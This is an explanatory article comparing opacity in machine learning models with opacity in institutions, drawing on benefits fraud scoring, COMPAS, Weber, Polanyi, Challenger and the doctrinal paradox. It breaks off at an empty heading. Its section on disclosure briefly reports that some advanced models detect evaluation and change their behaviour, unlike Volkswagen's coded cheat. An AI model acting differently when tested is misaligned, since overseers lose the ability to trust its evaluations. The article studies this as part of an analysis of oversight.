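# Opacity in AI systems and in institutions: how far the comparison holds

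## What the comparison claims

In discussions of artificial intelligence, opacity is the difficulty of finding out how a system gets from the information it receives to the decision it produces. The term is most often applied to machine learning, the method behind most current AI, in which a program adjusts itself to examples until it performs a task well. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, and the people who built the program often cannot say what it is. Courts, hospitals, tax offices and firms also reach decisions in ways that outsiders, and many insiders, cannot trace. Some writers conclude that the opacity of AI is the same problem in a new setting. Others think the resemblance is shallow and a poor guide to policy. The dispute is hard to follow because the people in it often compare different things: what produces the decisions, how much anyone can find out about them, or what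 the public may fairly demand.

### Two benefits offices

An invented example helps to keep these apart. In one town's benefits office, the clerks' office, clerks read each new claim and either pay it at once or send it to fraud review, which delays payment for several weeks. Their manual doesn't mention self-employed claimants, yet they send 30% of them to review and 10% of everyone else. In the next town's office, the scoring office, a computer model gives every claim a fraud score between 0 and 1, and any claim above a cut-off goes to review. The review rates are the same as in the first town. A memo records the cut-off, which is the same for all claimants. No document in either town explains the difference between the two groups. If each office has 1,000 self-employed claimants and 4,000 others, the self-employed are a fifth of the claimants but account for more than two-fifths of the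 reviews.

The gap may have an innocent reason. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that one of the main causes of overpayment in Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, was claimants not declaring all their earnings, and that most of these claimants were self-employed. That would justify some extra attention, but it would not show that three times as much is right. An auditor who knows only the two rates cannot tell whether the gap reflects a sound hunch about undeclared income or a prejudice against market traders.

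Real offices come close to the example. Britain's benefits ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions, uses a trained model to flag suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. An official then decides each case without knowing that the model referred it. The department's fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but that officials rejected referred requests from both groups at equivalent rates. The department has also piloted similar models for self-employment, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*.

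An institution is an organisation with offices, rules and members, such as a court, an agency, a hospital or a firm. A bureaucracy is an institution that runs on written rules and ranked offices. The clerks' treatment of self-employed claimants is an unwritten practice, meaning a regular way of doing things in an institution that affects outcomes but is in no official document. A practice must be regular, so one clerk's lapses on a single morning would not count, but it need not be secret or intended. The clerks may have picked up the habit from colleagues, and possibly none of them knows the office's overall rate.

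### How training produces the score

The scoring office has no such habit to point to. Its 30% comes from a learned component, a part of an AI system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers collect past cases with known answers, in this case old claims labelled by whether an investigator found fraud. They choose an architecture, which fixes the general form of the calculation but not the weights, the numbers that determine how much each piece of information counts. They also choose a loss function, a formula that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. A learning algorithm then works through the cases, adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Finally, the developers test the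 model on cases not used in training. If it does badly, they change the settings and train it again.

Suppose a model handles only self-employed claims and has a single weight *w*, which it turns into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). The weight starts at 0, so the score starts at 0.5. The first claim was fraudulent, so the right answer is 1, and the program raises the weight by a tenth of the shortfall, to 0.05. The second claim was honest, so the right answer is 0. The score is now about 0.51, and the program lowers the weight by a tenth of the excess, to just below 0. Over many thousands of claims, the increases and decreases come to balance where the score equals the share of fraud in the examples. If investigators had found fraud in a fifth of them, the weight settles around −1.39, which gives a score of 0.2.

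The programmer wrote the formula, the starting point and the size of the adjustment. The number −1.39 does not appear in the program, and the same program would produce a different number from another town's claims. Reading the code therefore shows how the program searches for a rule, but not which rule it found.

If self-employment has one weight, anyone can at least read off the result afterwards. In a neural network, where thousands or even billions of weights connect layers of simple calculating units, it may have no weight of its own. If the scoring office used such a network, it might never receive a claimant's employment status and still produce the 30%, because irregular monthly income and a few other details tend to go with self-employment and together raise the score. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that developers do not choose the values of the weights.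 Knowing the values is not enough either, since the weights interact in ways that make their joint effect almost impossible to work out. OpenAI, which builds such systems, gives much the same account in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), saying that its developers design the rules of training and not the behaviours that emerge.

Stein and Raidl distinguish two kinds of ignorance that remain even with full access to a model's workings. The first is not knowing which patterns in the world make the finished model score this trader's claim 0.8. The second is not knowing why training produced a model that treats traders this way. Similar questions arise in the clerks' office, where a visitor might ask why a clerk flagged a particular claim or how the habit of flagging such claims took hold.

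### Opaque to whom, and by when

The term "opacity" came to AI from an older debate about computer simulation. In the 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys observed that people who run a simulation cannot inspect most of the steps between its initial and final states. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he offered a general definition, which Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, calls the earliest and most frequently cited. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time *t* if X does not know, at *t*, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be steps or states that the person could cite in explaining the result. Humphreys called a process "essentially" opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thought most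 processes in computational science were essentially opaque because the calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to retrace.

On this definition, whether something is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay by the philosopher Eric Schliesser, illustrates this with the mathematical tables of the French Revolution. Human calculators each performed one small step and did not need to understand the rest, while a master mathematician could in principle check the whole.

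The *t* in Humphreys's definition is only a date, so someone who is ignorant on Monday may be well informed by Friday. It becomes a limit because people need answers by a certain time. In a related point about practice and principle, Humphreys noted that a weather model that takes a million years to run is useless for prediction. Later authors stated the time limit explicitly. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) quotes Beisbart and Räz, who argued that humans cannot follow a deep neural network's computations "within reasonable time". *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) paraphrases opacity as an inability to survey the steps "in a timely manner". Opacity is therefore a relation between a process and a person who cannot follow its steps from input to outcome in the time available.

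How opaque an office is depends on who is trying to understand it and how much time they have. A trader whose claim has gone to review may have one phone call to find out why, and to the trader both offices are opaque. In the clerks' office, a clerk with twenty years' experience may know exactly why the office is wary of traders, while a new manager with a week before an inspection does not. In the scoring office, the developer can open every weight and still be unable to explain a single score by the end of the day, though a research team with a year might manage it. Outsiders can also face secrecy, which Jenna Burrell lists as one of the sources of opacity. For example, the Department for Work and Pensions withholds both the architecture and the description of the training data from its public record of the advances model.

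Humphreys later extended the idea to neural networks. According to Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys argued that people build the hardware, software and architecture, but the computer constructs the details of the internal representations. The number of steps is then not the only obstacle, because people may be unable to interpret the patterns in the network. Schliesser, who also argues that bureaucracies generate their own opacity, takes the idea further and allows the opaque process to be computational, social or natural. Humphreys was more guarded about this broader use, and in the 2009 paper grants a parallel with research that groups divide among themselves, so that no one person understands all of it, but adds that the sources of opacity in computing are "very different".

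The definition is also easy to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), in its 2026 revision, notes that even bookbinding is opaque to some people in this sense, and cites Ramón Alvarado's complaint that calling a thing opaque in this way conveys nothing specific to it. So the claim that benefits clerks and fraud scores are both opaque is true but, on its own, nearly uninformative. A useful comparison needs degrees of opacity, and Humphreys's definition has none, since a single unknown element is enough to make something opaque. Beisbart's *Opacity thought through* (2021) proposes that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

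Beisbart adds that it is hard to say what counts as an element of a process. Described coarsely, the scoring office's process has one step, from claim to score, and everybody knows it. Described as individual multiplications, it has more steps than anyone could know, but hardly any of them seem relevant. The same problem arises for a clerk's decision, which can be described at any level from "read the form and flagged it" down to the firing of nerve cells. Anyone who calls the two offices equally opaque must describe both at the same level of detail, and it is not obvious what would count as the same level.

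### Three separate claims

The causal claim is that learned components shape outcomes in the way unwritten practices do, and it looks strong in the example. In each town, a regular pattern that nobody wrote down makes a self-employed claimant three times as likely to wait for money. Someone who had read only the manual, or only the code, would wrongly expect equal treatment. Rewriting the manual would not change the gap unless the clerks' habits changed too, and nor would tidying the scoring office's code if the weights stayed the same. When the British ministry found disparities that its model's accuracy did not justify, it decided to retrain the model.

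The knowledge claim is that AI systems and institutions are hard to understand to a similar degree and for similar reasons. It does not follow from the causal claim, because two causes can have the same effect even if one is much easier to study. Suppose an auditor spends a fortnight in each town. At the scoring office, the auditor can take a thousand old claims, change the details that go with self-employment, run the model again and measure how much the scores change. The auditor can repeat this as often as necessary, on an identical copy of the model each time. Clerks are harder to test this way because they get tired and behave differently once they suspect a test. But the auditor can interview clerks, which is impossible with the model, and one may recall that a supervisor told everybody years ago to watch out for taxi drivers. People who fully accept the causal claim can disagree about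 which office is easier to understand, and if either is much easier, the knowledge claim is false. Even if the two offices were about equally hard to understand, the reasons would hardly be similar.

The standards claim is that AI systems and institutions should therefore meet the same demands for transparency and explanation. This inference assumes that what an office owes its claimants depends only on how its decisions come about, or on how hard they are to trace, which many people would deny. If a government installs one scoring model in 300 towns, a fault in it delays claims in all of them, whereas a bad habit among one town's clerks mostly affects that town. That difference might be reason enough to hold the model to a stricter standard. Others might hold the clerks to a stricter standard, arguing that public officials can and should give reasons.

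Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity*, holds a mixed position of this kind. Marwala grants that human institutions have never been fully transparent and that AI replaces one form of opacity with another. But in Marwala's view, people can question a flawed human judgment and, with persistence, get it overturned, while they have little real chance to contest a biased algorithm that handles millions of decisions a day. The contrast is weaker where an official makes the final decision and the claimant can appeal, as under the rules for the British advances model.

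Someone can also want equal standards without believing either of the other claims. A trader who waits six weeks for money falls behind on the same rent in either town, and someone could demand the same explanation from both offices for that reason alone.

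## Sources of opacity in institutions and in AI systems

According to the knowledge claim, AI systems and institutions are hard to understand for similar reasons. A trader whose benefit claim has gone to fraud review may be unable to find out why for any of three reasons: somebody is withholding the answer, the answer is available but takes training to follow, or nobody in the office has an answer in a form that a person could use. These obstacles call for different remedies, so it matters whether clerks and models create the same ones. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished the three obstacles in machine learning in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), and many later classifications start from hers.

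### Burrell's classification and two revisions

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out Burrell's three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, by which a company or state protects itself. The second is technical illiteracy, since reading and writing code is a specialist skill. The third comes from the way learned models work at the scale of real applications. Training adjusts many weights together, while people reason about a few things at a time and expect each to mean something. One of Burrell's examples was a network that reads handwritten digits. A person explaining how to recognise an 8 would probably mention two closed loops. The network does not divide the task into loops, bars and diagonals, so someone who reads all its weights will not find the loops.

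*The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) proposes a remedy for each source of opacity. Better education and independent advisers would help people who lack technical skills, and developers could replace hard-to-interpret models with simpler ones, though this might reduce accuracy. Secrecy is harder to remove, because companies and governments have an interest in keeping it.

In *Through A Glass, Darkly* (2020), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman also distinguishes three kinds of opacity, but by what a court could do about them. He writes that a court order can deal with "proprietary" opacity and experts can deal with "complex" opacity. Neither works for "natural" opacity, which arises in some deep learning systems. Society would need new forms of explanation, or would have to accept that some machine decisions have no explanation, or keep machines from making those decisions. Chesterman's example is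 AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies that its programmers could not explain.

Burrell's technical illiteracy is a reader's lack of technical skill, whereas Chesterman's complex opacity arises in systems that have grown complicated as different people added to them. If everyone learned to program, technical illiteracy would disappear, but many of those systems would still need specialists. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that even a fully competent person may be unable to examine a model because it has too many connections. Developers may also retrain it within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version.

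Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge of how a system reached its output. Opacity is "shallow" when the person affected does not know but the institution could find out, as when a bank tells a customer only that the system has declined a credit card. It is "standard" when the experts do not know either, and "deep" when they could not find out however hard they tried. Müller adds that Burrell's general description of opacity, in which the recipient of a decision has no concrete sense of how or why it came about, fits only the shallow case.

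Deep opacity, in Müller's sense, concerns what a body of data might reveal. Suppose a benefits office publishes its claims without names. Nationality usually reveals little about who a claimant is, but it identifies the claimant if only one in the district comes from Bhutan. The office cannot rule out that someone will identify other claimants by combining its records with another dataset, or by a method that nobody has invented yet. A paper archive has the same problem because the problem lies in the data, though the danger is smaller when searching the archive takes months.

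Shallow opacity can arise wherever an institution uses data science to make decisions, but Müller thinks standard opacity is specific to machine learning. If that is right, the knowledge claim fails for the kind of opacity people usually mean when they call AI a black box.

### Official secrets and trained officials

Secrecy is the easiest source of opacity to match between institutions and AI systems. In 2013, Wisconsin police arrested Eric Loomis after a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to lesser charges. Before sentencing, the court ordered a report from COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from one to ten on how likely they are to commit further crimes. Its maker, Equivant, treats the formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how it had produced his scores. The judge still cited the assessment in justifying a six-year prison sentence.

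The formula may not be hard to understand. Chesterman reports that the equation for one of the program's scores weighs a history of violence and noncompliance against age, age at first arrest and education. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, concludes that any reviewer with statistical training could assess COMPAS if Equivant gave access. The company's employees withhold this information from the court much as officials might withhold a memo. Secrecy about AI is therefore a case of institutional secrecy, and the comparison holds almost by definition. Institutions also have some say over the opacity that remains, since, as *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out, decision-makers choose which algorithm to use.

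The German sociologist Max Weber described both secrecy and the advantage of experts a century before Burrell. In the part of *Economy and Society* reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, Weber argues that whoever is formally in charge of a bureaucracy, whether a monarch, an elected president, a parliament or the people themselves, faces its trained officials as a "dilettante facing the expert". Officials increase this advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. Weber accepts that diplomacy, military planning and firms with competitors need some secrecy, but thinks that officials extend it far beyond these cases because it gives them power. He says that bureaucracy invented the official secret. In the translation that Harper's published in *Weber* (2009), he adds that officials resist a legislature's attempts to inform itself and prefer it to be badly informed.

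The remedies look less separate in Weber's account than in Chesterman's scheme. A legislature that wins the right to see the files still needs someone to interpret them, and the people best able to do so may be the officials who wrote them. A court that ordered Equivant to hand over its formula would have less difficulty, because it could turn to many statisticians with no ties to Equivant. It would have more difficulty with a very large model that only the developer's own staff had studied.

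Weber was optimistic about disclosure in another respect. He held that every act of bureaucratic administration has, in principle, "rationally debatable" reasons behind it. The official has either applied a rule or weighed means against ends. If so, a secret file always conceals a reason that someone could state and others could dispute, and institutions have nothing like Chesterman's natural opacity.

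### Know-how that nobody can fully state

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, gave grounds for doubting this. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he explained that a cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers into a curve on that side, and that for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve needed is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

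The clerk with twenty years' experience may, like the cyclist, be unable to explain the skill. The clerk might say that a claim looked wrong because of its dates, but then pass another claim with the same dates. A court order would not produce the missing explanation, because the clerk is not withholding one. An expert witness might work out a rule that fits the clerk's past decisions, as a physicist can for the cyclist, but it would be the expert's rule, and the clerk might not recognise it.

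Machine learning can transfer this kind of know-how from people to AI systems. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes the observation that, before machine learning, people could not automate many tasks because they could not articulate what they knew. Training a model requires only examples, so nobody has to state the rules first. If the scoring office had labelled its old claims with an experienced clerk's decisions instead of investigators' findings, the model could have learned much of the clerk's know-how. The clerk's know-how and the model's weights would then both be hard to explain, partly because nobody had ever stated the rule.

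The model might still reach the clerk's decisions in a different way. Where the clerk responds to something odd in a claimant's account of a job, the model may respond to the postcode, and their decisions will agree until a claimant moves to a different postcode. People with a skill can also make it less opaque to colleagues by teaching it. Polanyi noted that they teach by example and by maxims, which are rough hints that help only someone who already has part of the skill. "Watch the round numbers" might mean a good deal to another clerk, but a model's weights contain no such hints.

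Wood and Rebera argue that practical judgment responds to features of a situation that no rule book could list, and that if anyone could codify this ability, developers would probably have built it into their systems already. This argument is stronger against hand-written programs than against learned ones, because training can reproduce part of a skill that nobody has codified. They also argue that no one can train a system on every factor that might matter to a decision. This does apply to learned models, but it concerns how well a model will decide unusual cases, not whether anyone can follow its steps.

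### The Challenger launch decision

Information can fail to reach the people who need it even when nobody is hiding it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure and its relations with regulators prevent people from knowing and understanding what goes on inside it. Her main case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* outlines the case. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail and advised against launching below 53°F. The temperature at lift-off was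 36°F. The usual explanation afterwards was that managers at NASA, the US space agency, had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

Vaughan also expected to find misconduct, but she reports in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that she found no broken rules in an archive of more than 200,000 documents. She found instead that engineers and managers had slowly changed what they regarded as normal. Most flights came back with undamaged boosters. When there was damage, it seemed to occur at random, and the engineers would find a local cause, fix it and see the next flights return without trouble. Each time, they first treated the damage as an increased risk and then, after analysis, reclassified it as acceptable. Over several years, in steps that each looked reasonable, they came to accept more and more damage. Vaughan calls this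 the normalisation of deviance.

NASA's Flight Readiness Review, held before every launch, should have caught the drift. It brought together people from all parts of the organisation, and people from outside each team tried hard to find flaws in that team's analysis. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers received far more paper than they could read. They relied on oral briefings, so they could challenge only what the booster team chose to present. Vaughan notes that rules for sharing information can make this worse by putting more documents on each desk, and that executive summaries leave things out.

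The evening before the launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold by telephone, without video. The Thiokol engineers, working to a deadline, divided the charts among themselves and faxed them without reviewing the full set together, and NASA managers found errors. Thiokol's group then muted its line to confer. Its senior managers overruled the engineers and came back with a recommendation to launch. Because the line had been muted, nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites expected the launch to be called off. Several participants had information that might have changed the outcome but said nothing. Some deferred to rank, and others felt they had not worked on the boosters recently enough to speak.

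The engineers later said they had lacked the data to convince NASA, but according to Vaughan they did have it. Two investigators who were not engineers afterwards plotted temperature against booster damage for all the launches and found a conclusive link with cold. No one on the booster team had thought to make that chart. In NASA's technical culture, arguments had to be backed by numbers, and the engineers' case that night rested partly on a worry they could not quantify. Vaughan thinks it would have been right, in such unfamiliar conditions, to listen to the intuitions of the people closest to the hardware. Polanyi's problem therefore added to the structural one, because the organisation had no accepted way to pass on knowledge that people could not put into numbers.

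Seventeen years later, something similar happened with the shuttle Columbia. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* recounts that launch cameras recorded a piece of foam striking the craft, and worried engineers asked for satellite images of the damage. NASA management refused, and Columbia broke up on its return. By then, Vaughan's book on Challenger had been in print for seven years. Two accidents at one agency cannot show how common structural secrecy is, but they suggest that publishing an explanation of the problem is not enough to fix it.

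The organisations that build and use AI have the same weakness. One team collects the training data, another trains the model and a ministry installs it, and a fact about the data that the first team finds too obvious to mention may never reach the ministry. There is much less room for structural secrecy inside a single neural network. A developer with full access can record every intermediate number and store them all on one machine, and the network has no equivalent of an employee who withholds information out of deference. But the developer may have no idea what most of the numbers stand for, whereas the investigators could see the point of their chart at once because they already understood every item on it, such as a temperature or a damaged booster.

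### Opacity that survives disclosure

Rost argues that disclosure becomes less effective as AI systems become more capable. His paper compares six arrangements for governing AI, ordered by how far the system's abilities exceed its overseers'. COMPAS is at the low end, where forced disclosure would restore most of what is missing. The most advanced models are at the high end, and some of them detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Rost holds that full access to the weights and training logs does not solve this problem. He presents the pattern only as a hypothesis, because he made all the ratings himself and the weakest oversight happens to apply to the most capable models.

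Institutions have also cheated on tests. Chesterman recalls that Volkswagen wrote software to game regulators' emissions tests. An investigator with the source code could find the instruction to cheat because a programmer had written it, but a model that has learned to behave differently when tested may not contain any such instruction.

Institutions and AI systems can also be too large to understand, even when their workings are disclosed. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that thousands of interacting rules can be too much for a person to understand, even when people wrote every one. A single readable rule can also have effects that its readers miss. Their example is a rule that refuses benefits to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

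Burrell's third source therefore combines scale with the fact that nobody chose a neural network's intermediate steps for their meaning. Large rule books share the scale, but somebody wrote each rule for a purpose. To find out whether institutions have any counterpart to the network's intermediate steps, it helps to set scale aside and consider an institution so small and open that nothing in it is hard to see.

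### Three judges and one verdict

A plaintiff sues for breach of contract before three judges. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant did what it forbade. Judge 3 thinks the defendant did the forbidden thing but that the contract was invalid.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
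| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A court's decision can be hard to explain even when every vote is public and each judge reasons correctly from their own findings. Suppose a plaintiff loses a contract case by two votes to one, although two of the three judges found that there was a contract and two found that there was a breach. The two judges who rejected liability did so for incompatible reasons, one finding no contract and the other no breach, and a majority of the court disagrees with each reason. The plaintiff's lawyer cannot tell which finding to appeal against. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, which became prominent through work by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager.

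Anyone can count three votes, so this verdict is not opaque if opacity means that a person cannot follow the steps from input to outcome. But the plaintiff still lacks a justification. Müller favours a definition by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, on which a process is opaque to people who cannot survey all the steps of its justification. By that definition the verdict is opaque to everybody, including the judges, because the court as a whole has no justification to survey. The verdict is also an exception to Weber's rule that debatable reasons stand behind every official act, since the court has no such reasons that a majority of its members would accept, even though each judge has their own.

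One might blame majority voting and look for a better procedure. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no procedure of a very broad kind avoids the problem. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge two separate propositions, the compound claim that both are true, and the negations of all three. The group's own judgments must be complete, so that it accepts either each proposition or its negation, and they must be logically consistent and include whatever follows from them. List and Pettit showed that no procedure can guarantee this while meeting three further conditions:

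- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every combination of views that the members might hold, provided each member is consistent.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The proof for three judges is short. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether the court accepts a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. If two votes are enough, one vote cannot be, because a two-to-one split would then make the court accept both a proposition and its negation. So the court accepts that there was a contract and a breach, with two votes each, but rejects liability, which has one vote, and this is inconsistent. If two votes are not enough, one vote must be, because otherwise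 a two-to-one split would leave the court with no view. The court then accepts liability on one vote and also accepts, on Judge 3's vote, that there was no contract, which is inconsistent too.

A similar split produces the same contradiction on any larger panel with an odd number of judges. On an even-numbered panel, a tie is enough, because a proposition and its negation then have equal support and the court must accept both or neither.

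A court can avoid this problem only by giving up one of the conditions. It can give up systematicity by voting on the contract and the breach separately and deducing the verdict from the results. The plaintiff then wins, although two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable. It can vote on liability alone, but then the plaintiff loses and the court takes no collective view of the grounds. Or it can give up anonymity by letting the presiding judge's opinion settle the matter. The theorem does not establish how often the problem will arise, and judges who broadly agree may never face it. When it does arise, the same public votes can support either verdict, depending on a procedural choice that may have nothing to do with the case.

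### The same table as three units

The table could also describe part of a neural network. Suppose that each of three units takes two readings from the case file, one for "contract" and one for "breach", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each unit adds its readings and outputs 1 if the total is above 1.5, and 0 otherwise. The final step adds the three outputs and returns "liable" if the sum is at least 2. Here the outputs are 1, 0 and 0, so the sum is 1 and the network returns "not liable". An analyst who summarised the network by averaging its readings would get two-thirds for both contract and breach, and would wrongly predict "liable".

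In both the court and the network, a person can know everything about the parts and still have no summary of them that accounts for the whole. This can happen with only three parts, so it does not depend on size. In both, the result also depends on how the parts are combined. A network that pooled the contract readings and the breach readings separately, and only then combined the two results, would report liability. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) remarks that in a sense deep neural networks are not opaque at all. That is true of the network here if opacity means hidden steps, because every number and sum is visible.

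The column headings are harder to apply to the network. Judge 2 found no breach, and can defend that finding, cite evidence and perhaps change it after talking to Judge 3. A unit in the network has no reasons to give for its output, and "contract" and "breach" are labels that an author added to make the example readable. Training does not label units. A real unit's output might track the validity of contracts, the length of the document or a mixture of features that has no name, and researchers would have to find out which.

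The theorem also does not limit what a network can do. Networks usually give some units more weight than others, which violates the anonymity condition, and their units output graded numbers rather than accepting or rejecting propositions. The readings from the middle of a network need not be logically consistent with its final result. Such inconsistency is a failing in a court, which owes the parties a coherent set of grounds, but in a network it is a failing only if an official presents the readings to a claimant as the grounds for the decision. The theorem does apply to a committee of separate models that each answer "Was there a contract?", "Was there a breach?" and "Is the defendant liable?", because each model then gives a verdict on a stated proposition.

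Judges can also notice the paradox and act on it. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a murder conviction could stand after the jury had heard a confession that the defendant said was coerced. Five of the nine justices held views that individually supported the conviction, four because they thought the confession voluntary and one because he thought it coerced but harmless. Yet a different majority considered it coerced. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought the confession voluntary but accepted that majority's finding. He then agreed with four colleagues that the confession had not been harmless, which provided the fifth vote for a new trial. He could do this because he understood how his vote would combine with the others, whereas a unit in a neural network has no access to the combined result.

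The contrast depends on describing the court at the level of its judges, since neither their nerve cells nor a network's units have reasons. But institutions consist of people who can usually say something about what they were judging, and no one can yet say even that much about most parts of a network. The sources of opacity compare as follows.

| Source of opacity | In institutions | In AI systems | Comparison |
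|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate secrecy | Officials withhold files and intentions | Firms withhold formulas and training data | Shared |
| Lack of expertise | Politicians depend on trained officials | Courts and claimants depend on technical experts | Shared |
| Scale | Thousands of interacting rules; 60 million shuttle parts | Up to billions of weights | Shared |
| Unforeseeable uses of data | Archives that someone may later combine | Large datasets that new methods may unlock | Shared, but greater for AI |
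| Know-how that nobody can state | Skilled staff can still teach it by example and hint | Models learn it from examples but offer no hints | Partly shared |
| Structural secrecy | Rank, distance and specialisation keep people apart | Arises among the teams around a model, hardly at all inside it | Partly shared |
| No reason for the whole | Members have reasons that do not add up to a collective one | Parts do not add up to a reason, and have none themselves | Partly shared |
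| Silence out of deference | Members keep relevant knowledge to themselves | No counterpart among a network's units | Peculiar to institutions |
| Steps that nobody chose for their meaning | Rare, since people write the rules and can usually say what they were judging | The normal result of training | Peculiar to AI |

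## How unwritten practices and learned components shape outcomes

A clerk's habit and a model's weights may be hard to understand for different reasons and still have the same effect on who waits for money. The causal claim concerns that effect. As an argument, it runs:

1. An institution's official rules leave many outcomes open, and unwritten practice settles them.
2. A model's code and stated objective leave many outputs open, and its learned components settle them.
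3. So learned components shape outcomes in the way that unwritten practices do.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion. Heavy rain and a broken turnstile can each determine how many people see a football match, but in different ways. Someone who accepts both premises still has to show that habits and weights have more in common than filling a gap. For example, they might arise in similar ways or respond similarly when somebody changes the rules.

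### Official structure and daily work

An organisation's formal structure is its chart of departments and posts, together with the goals and policies that link them. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) doubted the assumption, common among theorists who followed Weber, that organisations adopt such structures because they coordinate work well. Earlier studies had found that staff often broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and kept inspections too vague to coordinate anything.

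Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations also adopt structures because outsiders expect them. A hospital with the usual departments and procedures looks responsible, which helps it attract money and answer charges of negligence, whether or not the procedures help patients. But general procedures often fit particular cases badly, so strict enforcement would hinder the work, and close inspection would put the mismatch on public record. Such organisations let the work diverge from the formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave professionals to do their work, keep goals vague and avoid collecting awkward figures, such as a hospital's cure rates. Staff solve practical problems among themselves, sometimes against the rules, and trustees and accrediting agencies mostly take the arrangement on trust. Meyer and Rowan think this may be the most reasonable way to get people's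 best efforts in such a position, and they do not regard it as fraud.

If Meyer and Rowan are right, two hospitals can have the same organisation chart and treat patients quite differently. The argument applies less to a factory whose customers can easily judge the product, because its success depends on keeping the official structure close to the work. Meyer and Rowan built their theory on other people's studies and did not measure how far any organisation's work had drifted from its official structure.

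### Front-line officials who make policy

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Lipsky studies teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly and have wide discretion over what people get. He argues that the decisions they make, the routines they follow and the methods they invent to cope with pressure effectively become the policy they carry out. Officials higher up still set the main terms, such as benefit levels and categories of eligibility.

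Writing more rules does not necessarily reduce this discretion. Lipsky found that most welfare departments had encyclopaedic regulations that changed constantly, so staff could follow only the most basic ones. Police officers cannot arrest people for every offence they see, so they choose when to make an arrest. Some situations are too complicated for instructions, and the public wants officials to respond to special circumstances.

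Many of the routines come from having too many clients and too little time. In one legal services programme, staff gave eligible clients an appointment with a lawyer for the following week. No rule excluded people who could not wait a week, but about 40% of the clients missed their appointments. Lipsky allows that some of their problems may have gone away by then, but thinks it just as likely that some clients could not come and were afraid to say so, or took the wait as a sign that the office would not help.

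Staff can also work against a rule. US Veterans Administration hospitals were not allowed to treat outpatients, partly so that they would not compete with private doctors. The rules made an exception for "pre-bedcare", such as blood tests before an operation, for patients the hospital expected to admit. Doctors put many people in this category, but the hospitals admitted very few of them. Lipsky infers that doctors were using the category to treat people who needed care but not a bed. After the agency allowed outpatient treatment, the number of pre-bedcare patients at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 in five months, while 51 moved directly to the new programme, enough to account for the whole fall.

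The rules covered outpatients, so these doctors evaded the rules rather than filling a gap in them. A model's weights cannot override its code, because the program multiplies and adds as written whatever the weights are. A learned component can defeat only the code's purpose, because developers rarely manage to measure everything they care about.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

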